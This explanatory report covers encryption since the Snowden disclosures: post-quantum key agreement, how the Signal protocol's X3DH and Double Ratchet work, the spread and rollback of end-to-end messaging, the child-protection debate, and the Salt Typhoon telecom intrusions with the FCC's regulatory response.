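The replacement, ML-KEM, follows much the same steps as RSA key transport, but with a temporary key. The browser creates a new key pair for the connection and sends the public half. The server uses it to encrypt a random secret, and the browser decrypts the secret and then discards the key. The security of ML-KEM relies on equations with hundreds of unknowns and a small random error in each, which no publicly known method can solve quickly, even on a quantum computer.

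Browsers and servers normally use ML-KEM together with the older method. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* describes a hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519, which is Diffie-Hellman on Curve25519. The session key depends on both secrets, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods, and the traffic stays protected if only the newer mathematics proves flawed. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) concluded that new research on the underlying mathematical problems had not endangered anyone's encrypted data.

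In 2022, Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key agreement for all the sites it served, but a connection uses it only if the browser also supports it. The share of human web traffic using it was 29 percent at the start of 2025, according to InfoQ (2025), and passed half in late October, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) has the latest figure.

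| Date | Human traffic to Cloudflare with post-quantum key agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 29% | InfoQ |
| Late October 2025 | More than 50% | Cloudflare |
| 7 April 2026 | More than 65% | Cloudflare |
| Early December 2026 | 73% | GeekRadar |

The share is lower when automated programs are included. TechnologyChecker gives 57.3 percent of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.04 percent a year earlier. All these figures cover traffic only as far as Cloudflare's servers. Cloudflare decrypts the request there and may open a separate connection to the website's server. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) notes that this second connection can use a different method. A tap between Cloudflare and the site might therefore record traffic that a quantum computer could later decrypt, even if Ana's browser had used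 the new method.

About half of this traffic was protected within roughly three years of Cloudflare's switch in 2022. Forward secrecy had reached 90 percent of popular HTTPS sites just under three years after June 2013. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts connections and the other counts sites, and forward secrecy had a head start. But it suggests that companies don't always need a scandal to act within a few years. The newer change was unusually easy for them because a few browser makers could install it through automatic updates, Cloudflare could turn it on for millions of sites at once, and neither users nor site owners had to do anything. Companies also had a long warning, and Cloudflare had begun preparing in 2019.

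The next step is to replace the older signatures that websites still use to prove their identity. This depends on more people, because it requires new certificates that browsers accept. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026) set 2029 as its deadline for completing both steps. On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved it to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. The company could reasonably leave signatures until last, because a forged signature helps an attacker only while a connection is being set up. Someone who learns to forge a site's signature in 2035 could impersonate the site from then on, but could not use the forgery to read traffic recorded in 2026.

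The upgrade to key agreement could not wait in the same way, because it does not protect traffic that has already been recorded. Almost all the traffic that taps recorded before 2022 relied on older key agreement methods, with or without forward secrecy. If a suitable quantum computer is built, whoever holds those recordings can decrypt them, even if the websites have since upgraded.

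## End-to-end encrypted messaging

Even with HTTPS and forward secrecy, the company running a messaging service can read Ana's message. End-to-end encryption prevents this. Apple's iMessage already had it before June 2013. WhatsApp finished adopting it in 2016, and Messenger began making it the default in December 2023. Each had more than a billion users, and almost all of them only had to keep the app up to date.

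### First contact with someone who is offline

WhatsApp and Messenger both use the Signal protocol, which Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin developed for the app now called Signal. A web server is always online to agree on a key, but Ben's phone may be off when Ana first writes to him. The protocol solves this by having Ben's phone leave some public numbers on the provider's server in advance. *The X3DH Key Agreement Protocol* (Marlinspike and Perrin, 2016) sets out the method in full.

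Each phone has an identity key, a long-term pair of numbers, one secret and one public. Ben's phone uploads the public number along with two kinds of "prekey". The first is a signed prekey, which the phone replaces every week or month and signs with the identity key so that others can check where it came from. The second is a one-time prekey, which the phone uploads in batches, each key for a single new conversation.

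When Ana writes to Ben, her phone downloads his identity key, his signed prekey and one of his one-time prekeys from the server, which then deletes that one-time prekey. Her phone checks the signature, picks a temporary secret and does four Diffie-Hellman calculations. The real protocol uses elliptic curves, but the earlier example with the small numbers 2 and 19 illustrates the steps.

| Key | Secret number | Public number |
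|---|---|---|
| Ana's identity key | 7 | 14 |
| Ana's temporary key | 13 | 3 |
| Ben's identity key | 11 | 15 |
| Ben's signed prekey | 4 | 16 |
| Ben's one-time prekey | 8 | 9 |

For the first calculation, Ana's phone raises 16 to the 7th power, divides by 19 and gets a remainder of 17. Ben's phone will later get the same remainder by raising 14 to the power of his secret number, 4, and dividing by 19.

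| Ana's phone combines | Ben's phone combines | Both get |
|---|---|---|
| Her identity secret and his signed prekey | His signed prekey's secret and her identity key | 17 |
| Her temporary secret and his identity key | His identity secret and her temporary key | 10 |
| Her temporary secret and his signed prekey | His signed prekey's secret and her temporary key | 5 |
| Her temporary secret and his one-time prekey | His one-time prekey's secret and her temporary key | 6 |

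A one-way function mixes the four results into one shared secret. The first two results tie the secret to Ana's and Ben's identities, and the last two provide forward secrecy. Ana's phone deletes the 13 and sends the encrypted message with her two public numbers and a note of which prekeys it used. When Ben turns his phone on, it repeats the calculations, decrypts the message and deletes the 8. Someone who recorded the message and later stole the 7, the 11 and the 4 could not work out the last result, so the recording would stay unreadable.

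The server can run out of Ben's one-time prekeys if many people write to him while his phone is off. The phones then use only the first three calculations, and a thief who obtains the 11 and the 4 can decrypt the first message. That risk lasts until Ben's phone replaces its signed prekey and deletes the old secret.

### A new key for every message

After first contact, the phones change keys continually. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) describes two processes that run together, each named after the ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way.

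In one process, each phone feeds a secret called a chain key into a one-way function, which produces the next chain key and a key for one message. The phone encrypts the message with the message key, then deletes that key and the old chain key. Nobody can run the function backward to recover them.

The other process adds new secrets. Every message carries the sender's current public number. When Ben replies after receiving a new number from Ana, his phone picks a new secret, sends the matching public number and mixes the new Diffie-Hellman result into the keys. Ana's phone does the same when she answers him.

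Suppose a thief secretly copies the keys from Ana's phone just after she has sent two messages, and is also recording the line. The thief can't decrypt those messages, because the phone has already deleted their keys. If Ana sends a third message before Ben replies, the thief can decrypt it, and can decrypt Ben's reply too. But the reply makes Ana's phone pick a new secret, so the thief can't read what she sends after that. This recovery works only if the thief has lost access to the phone and does not interfere with the messages. It also doesn't protect old messages still stored on the phone, which the thief could have copied.

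Messages sometimes arrive late or in the wrong order, so each one carries a number that tells the receiving phone how far to advance the chain. The phone keeps the key for each missing message until that message arrives. In *The Double Ratchet*, Alwen, Coretti and Dodis (2019) note that no earlier messaging method had combined forward secrecy, recovery after a theft and immediate decryption.

End-to-end encrypted messaging hinders bulk collection more than the move to forward secrecy on websites did. An agency that stole a server's RSA key could once decrypt years of recorded traffic from every visitor. If it steals the keys from one phone, it can decrypt only a short stretch of that person's conversations, and it has to break into the next phone separately.

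Signal has also added protection against future quantum computers. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* describes this protection for the first contact, and a newer "Triple Ratchet" runs a post-quantum ratchet beside the old one. As with the hybrid method on websites, an attacker has to break both. Post-quantum keys are far larger than elliptic-curve keys, so the phones don't exchange a complete new one with every message. According to Perrin and colleagues, the post-quantum ratchet therefore needs more messages than the older one to recover from a theft.

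### How a provider could substitute keys

A dishonest provider could replace Ben's key with its own on Ana's phone, and Ana's key with its own on Ben's phone, then read every message it relayed. Both phones would still show the conversation as end-to-end encrypted. Unless Ana and Ben check each other's keys, they have, in Marlinspike and Perrin's words, "no cryptographic guarantee as to who they are communicating with".

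Signal lets users check for substituted keys with a safety number, a string of 60 digits calculated from both identity keys. Ana and Ben can read it to each other or scan a code when they meet. If the provider has substituted its own keys, the numbers on their phones differ. If the numbers match, the provider can't read the conversation by swapping keys, though it can still refuse to deliver messages or hold back one-time prekeys.

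Few people compare numbers to verify each other's keys. Apps can warn users when a contact's key changes, but it also changes when the contact buys a new phone, so most warnings are harmless and easy to ignore. Even so, a provider that substituted keys for millions of people would probably get caught, because some of them would compare numbers and publish what they found. The danger is greater for a single targeted person whose contacts never check.

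Key transparency lets the phones do most of the checking automatically. The provider keeps a public log of every user's keys, built so that it cannot change an old entry without leaving evidence. Ana's phone confirms that the key it received for Ben is in the log, and Ben's phone confirms that every key listed for him is his. To deceive Ana, the provider would have to put a false key in the log, where Ben's phone could find it, or show the two phones different logs. Outside auditors make the second method harder by checking that the log stays consistent. WhatsApp introduced such a log in 2023, and Apple added an optional version to iMessage the same year.

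Neither method protects against a provider that changes the app. An update could copy Ana's messages before encrypting them, and her safety number would still match. Researchers can inspect the apps, and Signal publishes its code, so a provider that secretly sent such an update to everyone would risk being caught.

### When the services changed

Apple launched iMessage in October 2011, and Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) describes the service as end-to-end encrypted from the start. Marlinspike's first messaging app, TextSecure, came out in 2010 and later became part of Signal. Both predate the disclosures, though TextSecure had few users.

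Among the large services, WhatsApp has the timing that best fits a response to the Snowden disclosures. In November 2014, 17 months after the first reports, it announced that it had begun using Signal's protocol for text messages between Android phones. On 5 April 2016, it announced that the protocol covered every message, call, photo and group chat between up-to-date apps on all kinds of phone. Between the two announcements, WhatsApp grew from about 600 million to more than a billion users.

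| Service | End-to-end encryption by default | Time from June 2013 | Reported users |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMessage | October 2011 | 20 months before | No regular count |
| Signal | From its launch, in stages in 2014 and 2015 | 1 to 2 years | Tens of millions a month by the early 2020s |
| WhatsApp | Completed April 2016 | 2 years 10 months | More than 1 billion |
| Google Messages, between Android phones | From 2021 for chats between two people | 8 years | More than 1 billion with RCS in late 2023 |
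| Messenger | From December 2023 | 10 years 6 months | More than 1 billion |
| RCS between Android and iPhone | From May 2026, in beta, with supporting carriers | Nearly 13 years | No count |

Facebook, now Meta, added encrypted "secret conversations" to Messenger as an option in 2016. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in March 2019 to build the company's products around private, encrypted communication, but Messenger did not get end-to-end encryption by default until nearly five years later. Zuckerberg testified in a New Mexico court case that safety concerns were "a large part of the reason why it took so long", according to Tech Edition's *Meta to remove end-to-end encryption option from Instagram direct messages*.

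The user numbers are counts of people, not messages, and come mostly from the companies. They don't show what share of the world's private messages providers could read in any year. Within three years of the disclosures, WhatsApp went from being able to read the content of all new messages to almost none, leaving aside old versions of the app and key substitution.

### The influence of the disclosures

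Apple responded to the PRISM reports in June 2013 by stating that it could not decrypt iMessage conversations. The encryption predated the disclosures, which gave Apple a reason to advertise it.

WhatsApp's founders gave a different explanation. In March 2014, eight months before the app's first end-to-end encrypted messages, Jan Koum wrote that he had grown up in the Soviet Union, where his mother avoided discussing things on the phone. He mentioned his childhood again when WhatsApp completed its encryption in 2016. His upbringing explains why he cared about private conversation, but it doesn't explain the timing, because he already cared before June 2013, when WhatsApp lacked end-to-end encryption. The availability of a ready-made protocol, the company's rapid growth and public alarm about surveillance could each have affected the timing.

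In *Looking back at the Snowden revelations*, Matthew Green says that Snowden may not deserve direct credit for the spread of encrypted messaging, but that concern over the surveillance he revealed almost certainly played a role. That judgment is reasonable for WhatsApp, but the connection is much weaker for Messenger and RCS because so much else happened in the decade or more before they changed.

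### Surveys and the effect of defaults

A Pew Research Center survey published in March 2015 found that 87 percent of American adults had heard of the government's surveillance programs. Of those, 34 percent (30 percent of all adults) had taken at least one step to hide or shield their information from the government. Many of the steps, such as changing privacy settings on social media or using it less, would not have stopped an agency from reading a message at the provider.

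Surveys also rely on what people say about themselves. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), by the Microsoft researcher Sören Preibusch, instead used records of web searches and browsing, and found that public interest in privacy rose briefly after the disclosures but behavior hardly changed. The two findings are compatible, since a person can change one setting and otherwise carry on as before.

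Even at the more hopeful figure, an encrypted app would have protected few conversations, because both people need to have it. If 30 percent of people installed it, the chance that two random people both had it would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. The chance that all five people in a random group had it would be about 0.2 percent. Friends often choose apps together, so the real figures would be higher, but the calculation shows why an optional app can stay small even when many people like the idea.

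When a provider turns on encryption by default, users don't have to choose it. Two of WhatsApp's founders decided to do this, using a protocol from a small outside group that had received some of its funding from the US government. Facebook, which had bought WhatsApp in 2014, let the work continue. Meta's Zuckerberg later went ahead with encrypting Messenger despite objections from senior staff. A handful of people did far more to keep governments from obtaining readable messages than the 30 percent who acted on their own, and much of the public may not have noticed.

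### Text messages between Android and iPhone

For years, a text from an iPhone to an Android phone traveled as SMS, which carriers can read. Apple began supporting SMS's replacement, Rich Communication Services (RCS), in 2024, at first without end-to-end encryption. On 11 May 2026 Apple and Google began adding it, using a standard called Messaging Layer Security. Google already offered encrypted chats between Android phones (Weber, 2026, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*).

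RCS encryption is on by default, but it depends on more organizations than WhatsApp's did. Both phones need recent software, and Daring Fireball's *iOS 26.5 Includes Beta Support for End-to-End Encrypted RCS Messaging* (2026) notes that both people's carriers must support the encryption. Its author doubts that all RCS messages will ever be end-to-end encrypted. According to MacRumors' *End-to-End Encrypted RCS Messages Referenced in Latest iOS 26.3 Beta* (2026), Apple's software includes a setting that lets carriers turn the encryption on or off. Because local rules may forbid end-to-end encryption in some places, the standard requires phones to show users whether a chat has it.

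Engadget's *iOS end-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling today in beta* reported that AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon supported end-to-end encrypted RCS messaging in the United States on the first day. The European carriers on Apple's initial list were 1&1, O2 and Telekom, all in Germany, according to heise online's *End-to-end encryption for RCS with iOS 26.5*. Three Japanese carriers had joined by September, according to ケータイ Watch's *携帯3社がAndroidとiPhone間の「RCS」対応、暗号化も グーグルが案内* (2026).

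In early November 2026, no Swiss carrier supported even unencrypted RCS on the iPhone. Rechsteiner (2026) reported in *iOS 27.3 Beta* that encrypted RCS had appeared on Swisscom's network in a test version of Apple's software. Swisscom would not confirm a date and said the schedule was up to the phone makers. Until carriers and phone makers add support, Swiss users who text between iPhones and Android phones without a separate app such as WhatsApp still send SMS without end-to-end encryption.

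### What stays readable

Cloud backups are the largest gap in the protection of message content. WhatsApp offered end-to-end encrypted backups only in 2021, five years after it finished encrypting messages, and users had to turn them on. Apple keeps a key to ordinary iCloud backups, and those backups can be used to unlock stored iMessages. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection removes that access, and Britain later made legal demands over it.

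RCS has the same weakness. EFF warns that an iPhone user's backup may contain readable RCS messages unless the user has turned on Advanced Data Protection. Google Messages encrypts the text in its backups end to end, but not photos and other media. Ben's phone also has the conversation, so even if Ana protects her own backup, his may still contain a readable copy.

The provider also needs some metadata to deliver messages. If Ana writes to a group of 50 people, an ordinary service has to know which 50 phones should get the message. From that list, the provider can identify 1,225 pairs of people who may know one another without reading any messages. Signal encrypts group membership lists so that its server can't read them, but many services do not. The numbers attached to each message can also reveal which messages belong to the same conversation. Perrin and colleagues describe a version of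 the protocol that encrypts these numbers, though the server still needs some way to deliver the message.

Some services never made end-to-end encryption the default. Telegram offers it in "secret chats" between two people, but stores ordinary chats, including all groups, on its servers in a form it can decrypt. Telegram's reputation for privacy makes this easy to overlook. A government with legal power over the company, or a thief inside its systems, could get far more from Telegram than from WhatsApp.

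### Instagram's withdrawal

Meta has also reversed the change on one service, Instagram. In March 2026 it announced that it would end end-to-end encrypted messages there, and it did so on 8 May. A Meta spokesperson said that "very few people were opting in". Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram* reported that Meta told people who wanted encrypted messages to use WhatsApp. Instagram messages still have ordinary transport encryption, so the withdrawal did not help someone tapping a cable. But Meta can again read the content when it needs to, according to Euronews' *Instagram is dropping end-to-end encrypted chats. This is what is changing* (2026), so it can be ordered to produce it.

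Use may well have been low, but that is poor evidence that people didn't want encryption. Sifaoui (2026) points out in *Built to fail* that the feature was off by default and available only in some regions. The Global Encryption Coalition, whose members include Mozilla, argued that low use was a reason to make encryption the default. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* adds that Meta had not explained what would happen to encrypted conversations that users did not download.

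Sifaoui suggests two further motives for the withdrawal. The first is a US law on intimate images posted without consent, which took full effect 11 days later, on 19 May, though she says nobody has established that the timing was deliberate. The law requires companies to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, so it does not plainly require them to scan private messages in advance. The second motive is commercial, since readable messages are more useful for advertising and moderation. This is plausible but also unproven.

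Her comparison with WhatsApp is more convincing. Removing encryption from WhatsApp would anger people who have had it since 2016, while few Instagram users had encryption to lose. Default encryption therefore protects more people at first and is also harder to remove.

### The child-protection case

The main argument against default encryption is that it prevents companies from finding child abuse. A provider that can read messages can compare each image with a database of known abuse images and look for signs that an adult is grooming a child. US companies send what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. With end-to-end encryption, the provider's server can't make these checks.

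Some Meta executives made this argument before the company encrypted Messenger. Monika Bickert, its head of content policy, wrote in March 2019, "We are about to do a bad thing as a company", according to documents described in Reuters' *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'* (2026). An internal briefing estimated that encrypting Messenger would have cut Meta's reports of child nudity and sexual exploitation images in the previous year by 65 percent, from 18.4 million to 6.4 million. According to a later version, also reported by Reuters, Meta would have been unable to volunteer data to police in 600 child exploitation cases, 1,454 sextortion cases, 152 terrorism cases and nine threatened school shootings.

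Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, raised the concern that abusers could find children and one another on Facebook, then move straight to Messenger, according to heise online's *Meta in court*. This makes Messenger riskier than a service where people usually need a phone number to make contact. Someone could reasonably support default encryption on WhatsApp and still worry about adding it to a social network where children have profiles.

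NCMEC recorded about seven million fewer reported incidents in 2024 than in 2023 and attributed most of the decline to Meta's encryption, according to IBTimes UK. In testimony reported by MLex, an NCMEC witness described a "severe decline" in the number and quality of reports that year, followed by some improvement. An investigation by the Associated Press and the television program Frontline found that the industry's move to encrypted messaging was making abuse harder to detect as sexual blackmail of teenagers surged. The companies defend their safeguards (Associated Press, *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies’ choices make abuse harder*, 2026).

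These figures are good evidence that companies detected less, but they don't measure how much abuse took place or how many children the missing reports would have helped. One image shared thousands of times can generate thousands of reports, while a single report about grooming may lead the police to a child in immediate danger. Seven million fewer reported incidents therefore doesn't mean seven million more unsolved crimes, though some of the lost reports probably mattered. The cases in Meta's briefing are more informative than the totals, because the company had offered data to the police in each of them.

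Defenders of encryption reply that companies have other ways to detect abuse. A child who receives a threatening message can report it, and the phone can send the readable text to the company. The company can also look for suspicious behavior, such as an adult contacting many children who don't know him. But reporting depends on a victim or witness willing to speak, and patterns of contact can't identify an abuse image passed between two willing adults.

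*Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments*, from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, proposes checking images before they are uploaded. Before encrypting a picture, the sender's phone would calculate its digital fingerprint and compare it with those of known abuse images. This could stop many known images without giving the provider access to every message. But the same system could check for other pictures if the list were changed, so the safeguard would depend partly on trust in the organization that controls the list and the governments able to pressure it. Detecting new images or grooming would require software on the phone to classify private content, with a greater risk of false accusations.

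Police also argue that encryption stops a provider from supplying messages under a valid warrant. They can still seize a phone, get a readable backup or obtain the conversation from a participant, but each method takes more work and may come too late to prevent a crime. Opponents of such access answer that if a provider can read messages, a hostile government, a criminal who breaks in or a dishonest employee could read them too. Children and victims of abuse also need protection from those people. The benefits of encryption are harder to count than reports to NCMEC, since nobody records the messages that a thief or an agency failed to read.

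The New Mexico case has added another objection. An essay quoted in Schneier's *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption* (2026) argues that using a company's internal warnings against it teaches its lawyers that "ignorance is safer than inquiry". Companies might then stop studying the risks of their own products. This is a real danger, but courts could hardly judge whether Meta acted responsibly without seeing what its executives knew.

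Lawmakers are still proposing rules on scanning and company liability. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026) warned in December that the US defense bill could include one such measure. An EU law that allowed companies to voluntarily scan messages lapsed in 2026, yet German police continued to receive more than 10,000 tips about child abuse a month, according to Meister (2026) in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. This suggests that the lapse did not stop the tips, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of encryption, because companies can still report what they find in public posts, unencrypted files and messages that users send them.

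## Telephone networks after the Salt Typhoon intrusions

End-to-end encryption in WhatsApp or iMessage does not protect ordinary phone calls or SMS messages, which telephone companies can still access. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American internet and telephone companies. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon, and the US government has adopted the name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). The hackers got inside the carriers' own machines, whereas the surveillance exposed in 2013 had mostly relied on copying traffic from cables or on legal orders.

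### What the intruders reached

The FBI and CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, confirmed in October that an investigation was under way. On 13 November the FBI and CISA (2024) reported that the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

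Call records were the largest loss. Officials said the hackers took metadata on many Americans, according to Pakistan Today's *US adds 9th telcom to list of companies hacked*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned that data stolen this way could let Chinese intelligence follow people's communications and movements around the world.

The hackers listened to far fewer people. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the hackers obtained live phone calls of specific targets. According to Senator Ron Wyden's office, Vice President JD Vance later revealed that they had compromised his and Donald Trump's communications.

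The information about court orders may have been the most valuable to a spy. To carry out a wiretap, a carrier enters the target's number into a system that copies the calls and sends them to the police or the FBI. A list of those numbers could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching. The Congressional Research Service noted press reports that the hackers may have targeted the wiretap systems. The FBI and CISA confirmed only that the hackers copied some of the information, which doesn't establish that they controlled the systems or could start wiretaps.

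*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Salt Typhoon hackers breached at least nine major US telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies, a figure that probably covers a wider campaign. The NSA has linked Chinese companies that supply the country's Ministry of State Security and military to activity that partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon. Chinese officials call the allegations disinformation.

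### Why an intruder can read calls and texts

When Ana calls Ben on her mobile, her phone normally encrypts the call only as far as the carrier's radio network. The carrier decrypts it there and passes it through its own equipment, and perhaps another carrier's, to Ben. An SMS travels in much the same way and waits on a server if Ben's phone is off. Like a messaging provider that uses only transport encryption, the carrier has access to the content, so someone who takes over a machine that handles it can hear the call or read the text without breaking any encryption.

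| What Ana uses | What an intruder inside her carrier can learn |
|---|---|
| Ordinary call | The conversation, both numbers, the time and length, roughly where Ana was |
| SMS | The text, both numbers, the time, roughly where Ana was |
| Message in an end-to-end encrypted app | That her phone contacted the app's servers, when, how much data passed, roughly where she was |

Using an app also keeps Ben's number out of the carrier's call records. The app's provider may hold that metadata instead, but an intruder would have to break into a second company to get it.

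### Why carriers could not simply encrypt everything

To encrypt a call end to end, as WhatsApp does, both phones have to agree on a key. The telephone network connects old and new phones on carriers all over the world, including landline handsets that can't do the necessary calculation. Two new phones could do this, but a call to an old one would have to go through unencrypted or fail. Mail companies faced a similar choice with STARTTLS, even though they only had to protect the connection between their servers. Even encrypted RCS, a replacement for SMS, has spread slowly.

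Carriers depend on old signaling protocols to tell one another where a phone is and how to reach it. A 2022 report commissioned by CISA described critical weaknesses in two of them, SS7 and Diameter, according to EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the report through a lawsuit. Encrypting the content of calls would not fix these weaknesses, because the networks would still need signaling to find the phone being called. A carrier that dropped SS7 on its own would risk losing its connection to others that still used it.

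The law is another obstacle. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to be able to intercept a customer's communications under a court order and deliver them to the government unobtrusively. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, extended this duty to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

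CALEA does not ban end-to-end encryption. It doesn't let the police dictate a network's design or require a carrier to decrypt messages it has no key for. But Congress passed the law to preserve wiretapping as technology changed, and a carrier that encrypted all its calls end to end could expect a long fight with the government.

### The advice to use encrypted apps

The quickest remedy was to move sensitive conversations off the telephone network. In early December 2024 US agencies and their foreign partners published guidance urging network engineers to use end-to-end encryption as much as possible, according to Cooley's *Federal law enforcement recommends encrypted and ephemeral messaging* (2025). The FBI, which had long complained that encryption kept evidence from investigators, was also advising Americans to use end-to-end encrypted communications, as Help Net Security reported.

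On 18 December, less than three months after the first press report, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to "use only end-to-end encrypted communications" and suggested Signal or a similar app. CISA wrote this guidance, *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024), for people whom spies were likely to target, but described the advice as applicable to everyone. In an accompanying alert, CISA (2024) told highly targeted people to assume that all their mobile communications were at risk of interception or manipulation.

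The advice does not show how many people changed their habits. App downloads would be a poor measure, because Ana may already have had WhatsApp and just started using it for more of her calls. She can use it to call Ben only if he has it too, and her bank or doctor may still ring her ordinary number.

Moving to an encrypted messaging app does not protect people whose phones or accounts are compromised. According to Expert Insights' *CISA Warns of Rising Global Campaigns Targeting Secure Messaging Apps*, CISA later told people to check their messaging accounts for devices linked without permission. A spy who links a computer to a user's account may receive readable copies of the user's messages without breaking the encryption. CISA also advised against login codes sent by SMS, which someone with access to the carrier's network could read.

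### Getting the intruders out

Carriers had to find the intruders, remove them and keep them from returning. According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

Removing the hackers was harder than fixing the flaws they had used to get in. In August 2025 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (2025) warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were getting into carriers' large backbone routers, which are difficult to monitor. The hackers often altered the routers' settings and built-in software to avoid detection and keep their access, so they could remain inside even after a carrier fixed the original flaw.

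T-Mobile caught its intruders early. After months of searching for suspicious activity in 2024, its cybersecurity chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. SC Media reports that T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach. Other carriers took longer, and the hackers had not been fully evicted as of December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Wyden legislation would mandate FCC cybersecurity rules for telecoms*.

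In October 2025 the carriers' trade groups told the FCC that companies had sped up security updates, tightened access controls, closed unnecessary outbound connections and improved their searches for intruders. These measures are sensible, but listing them doesn't show how many machines the hackers still controlled.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reported in August 2026 on a congressional investigation which found that three Chinese state-owned companies had kept equipment, data center space or network connections in the United States despite federal restrictions. This left some possible routes into US networks open. One of the companies' networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That alone does not prove the company helped the hackers, since networks routinely carry traffic for unrelated parties, but it gave investigators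 a reason to look further.

### The FCC's rules

The FCC first tried to require better security. On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, it adopted a ruling that CALEA required carriers to protect their networks against all unlawful interception. It reasoned that carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, limiting employees' access and requiring a second proof of identity at login. The ruling took effect immediately, and the FCC also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to prepare cybersecurity plans.

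In February, three trade groups asked the FCC to reconsider. On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, it voted 2 to 1 to withdraw the ruling and the proposed rules. The majority argued that the relevant section of CALEA covers only interception within a carrier's "switching premises", and that the FCC could not enforce the law directly without first adopting rules. It also preferred voluntary cooperation, which it said had already produced new commitments from carriers. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) welcomed the decision, saying it let companies adapt quickly to changing threats.

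The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, replied that the hack had shown how few incentives companies had to fix their weaknesses (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). Senator Maria Cantwell's office also complained that the breached carriers had lobbied heavily for the change (*Cantwell Slams Efforts by Brendan Carr’s FCC to Weaken Cybersecurity Protections*, 2025).

The majority's reading of the statute is plausible, since the words "switching premises" appear in it. Its security argument is weaker, because an intruder can enter through an office computer or a neglected router and work toward the switches. Guarding only the switches leaves those entry points exposed. Replacing default passwords is very unlikely to become bad advice, even as threats change. The FCC also can't enforce a voluntary promise the way it can enforce a rule.

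Some binding requirements remained, including the FCC's August 2025 requirement that operators of undersea cables adopt cybersecurity plans. On 29 July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the FCC's withdrawal of the January ruling was itself a rule, which the FCC should have sent to Congress before it took effect. This opinion did not by itself restore the ruling.

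The 2022 report on signaling became public in November 2026. CISA had shared it with federal agencies and members of Congress but refused to publish it. EPIC requested it in 2024 and sued for it in 2025. According to Gallagher, the report warned that US networks could be "readily compromised from anywhere in the world". Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said in a statement that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks.

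That is possible but far from certain. A former US official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another former official said the hackers did not use it to get in. Repairing SS7 alone would therefore not have stopped the intrusions. Wyden's case depends on Congress responding with broader rules that cover the missing security updates and weak logins he has elsewhere blamed for the breach.

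### The contrast with 2013

After the MUSCULAR disclosure, Yahoo encrypted the traffic between its data centers in five months, without help from the carrier that owned the cable. The carriers in 2024 could not solve their problem this way, because the intruders were inside machines that handled readable calls. More than two years after the first reports on Salt Typhoon, ordinary calls and SMS were still readable inside the carriers, so any intruder who remained there could intercept them.

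Individual users were much better prepared in 2024. Suppose Ana and Ben exchanged 100 messages a month, 80 on WhatsApp and 20 by SMS. Even before the intrusions were exposed, an intruder inside the carrier could not read the 80 WhatsApp messages. If Ana and Ben moved 15 of the SMS messages to WhatsApp after CISA's warning, they would raise the protected share to 95 percent in an afternoon, without any action by the carrier. Switching apps can therefore protect users much faster than repairing the network can, but it protects only the conversations they move.

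### The argument over built-in access

Security engineers have long warned that a system that lets police listen to calls can also let spies listen, and critics of built-in access see Salt Typhoon as proof. A wiretap system must be able to copy calls secretly, and it keeps a record of whom the government is watching. *Wyden Presses Biden Administration to Secure U.S. Wiretapping Systems Following Reported Hack* (2024), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, called for mandatory security standards for these systems. A more radical conclusion is that no standard can make them safe enough, because an intelligence service needs to break in only once.

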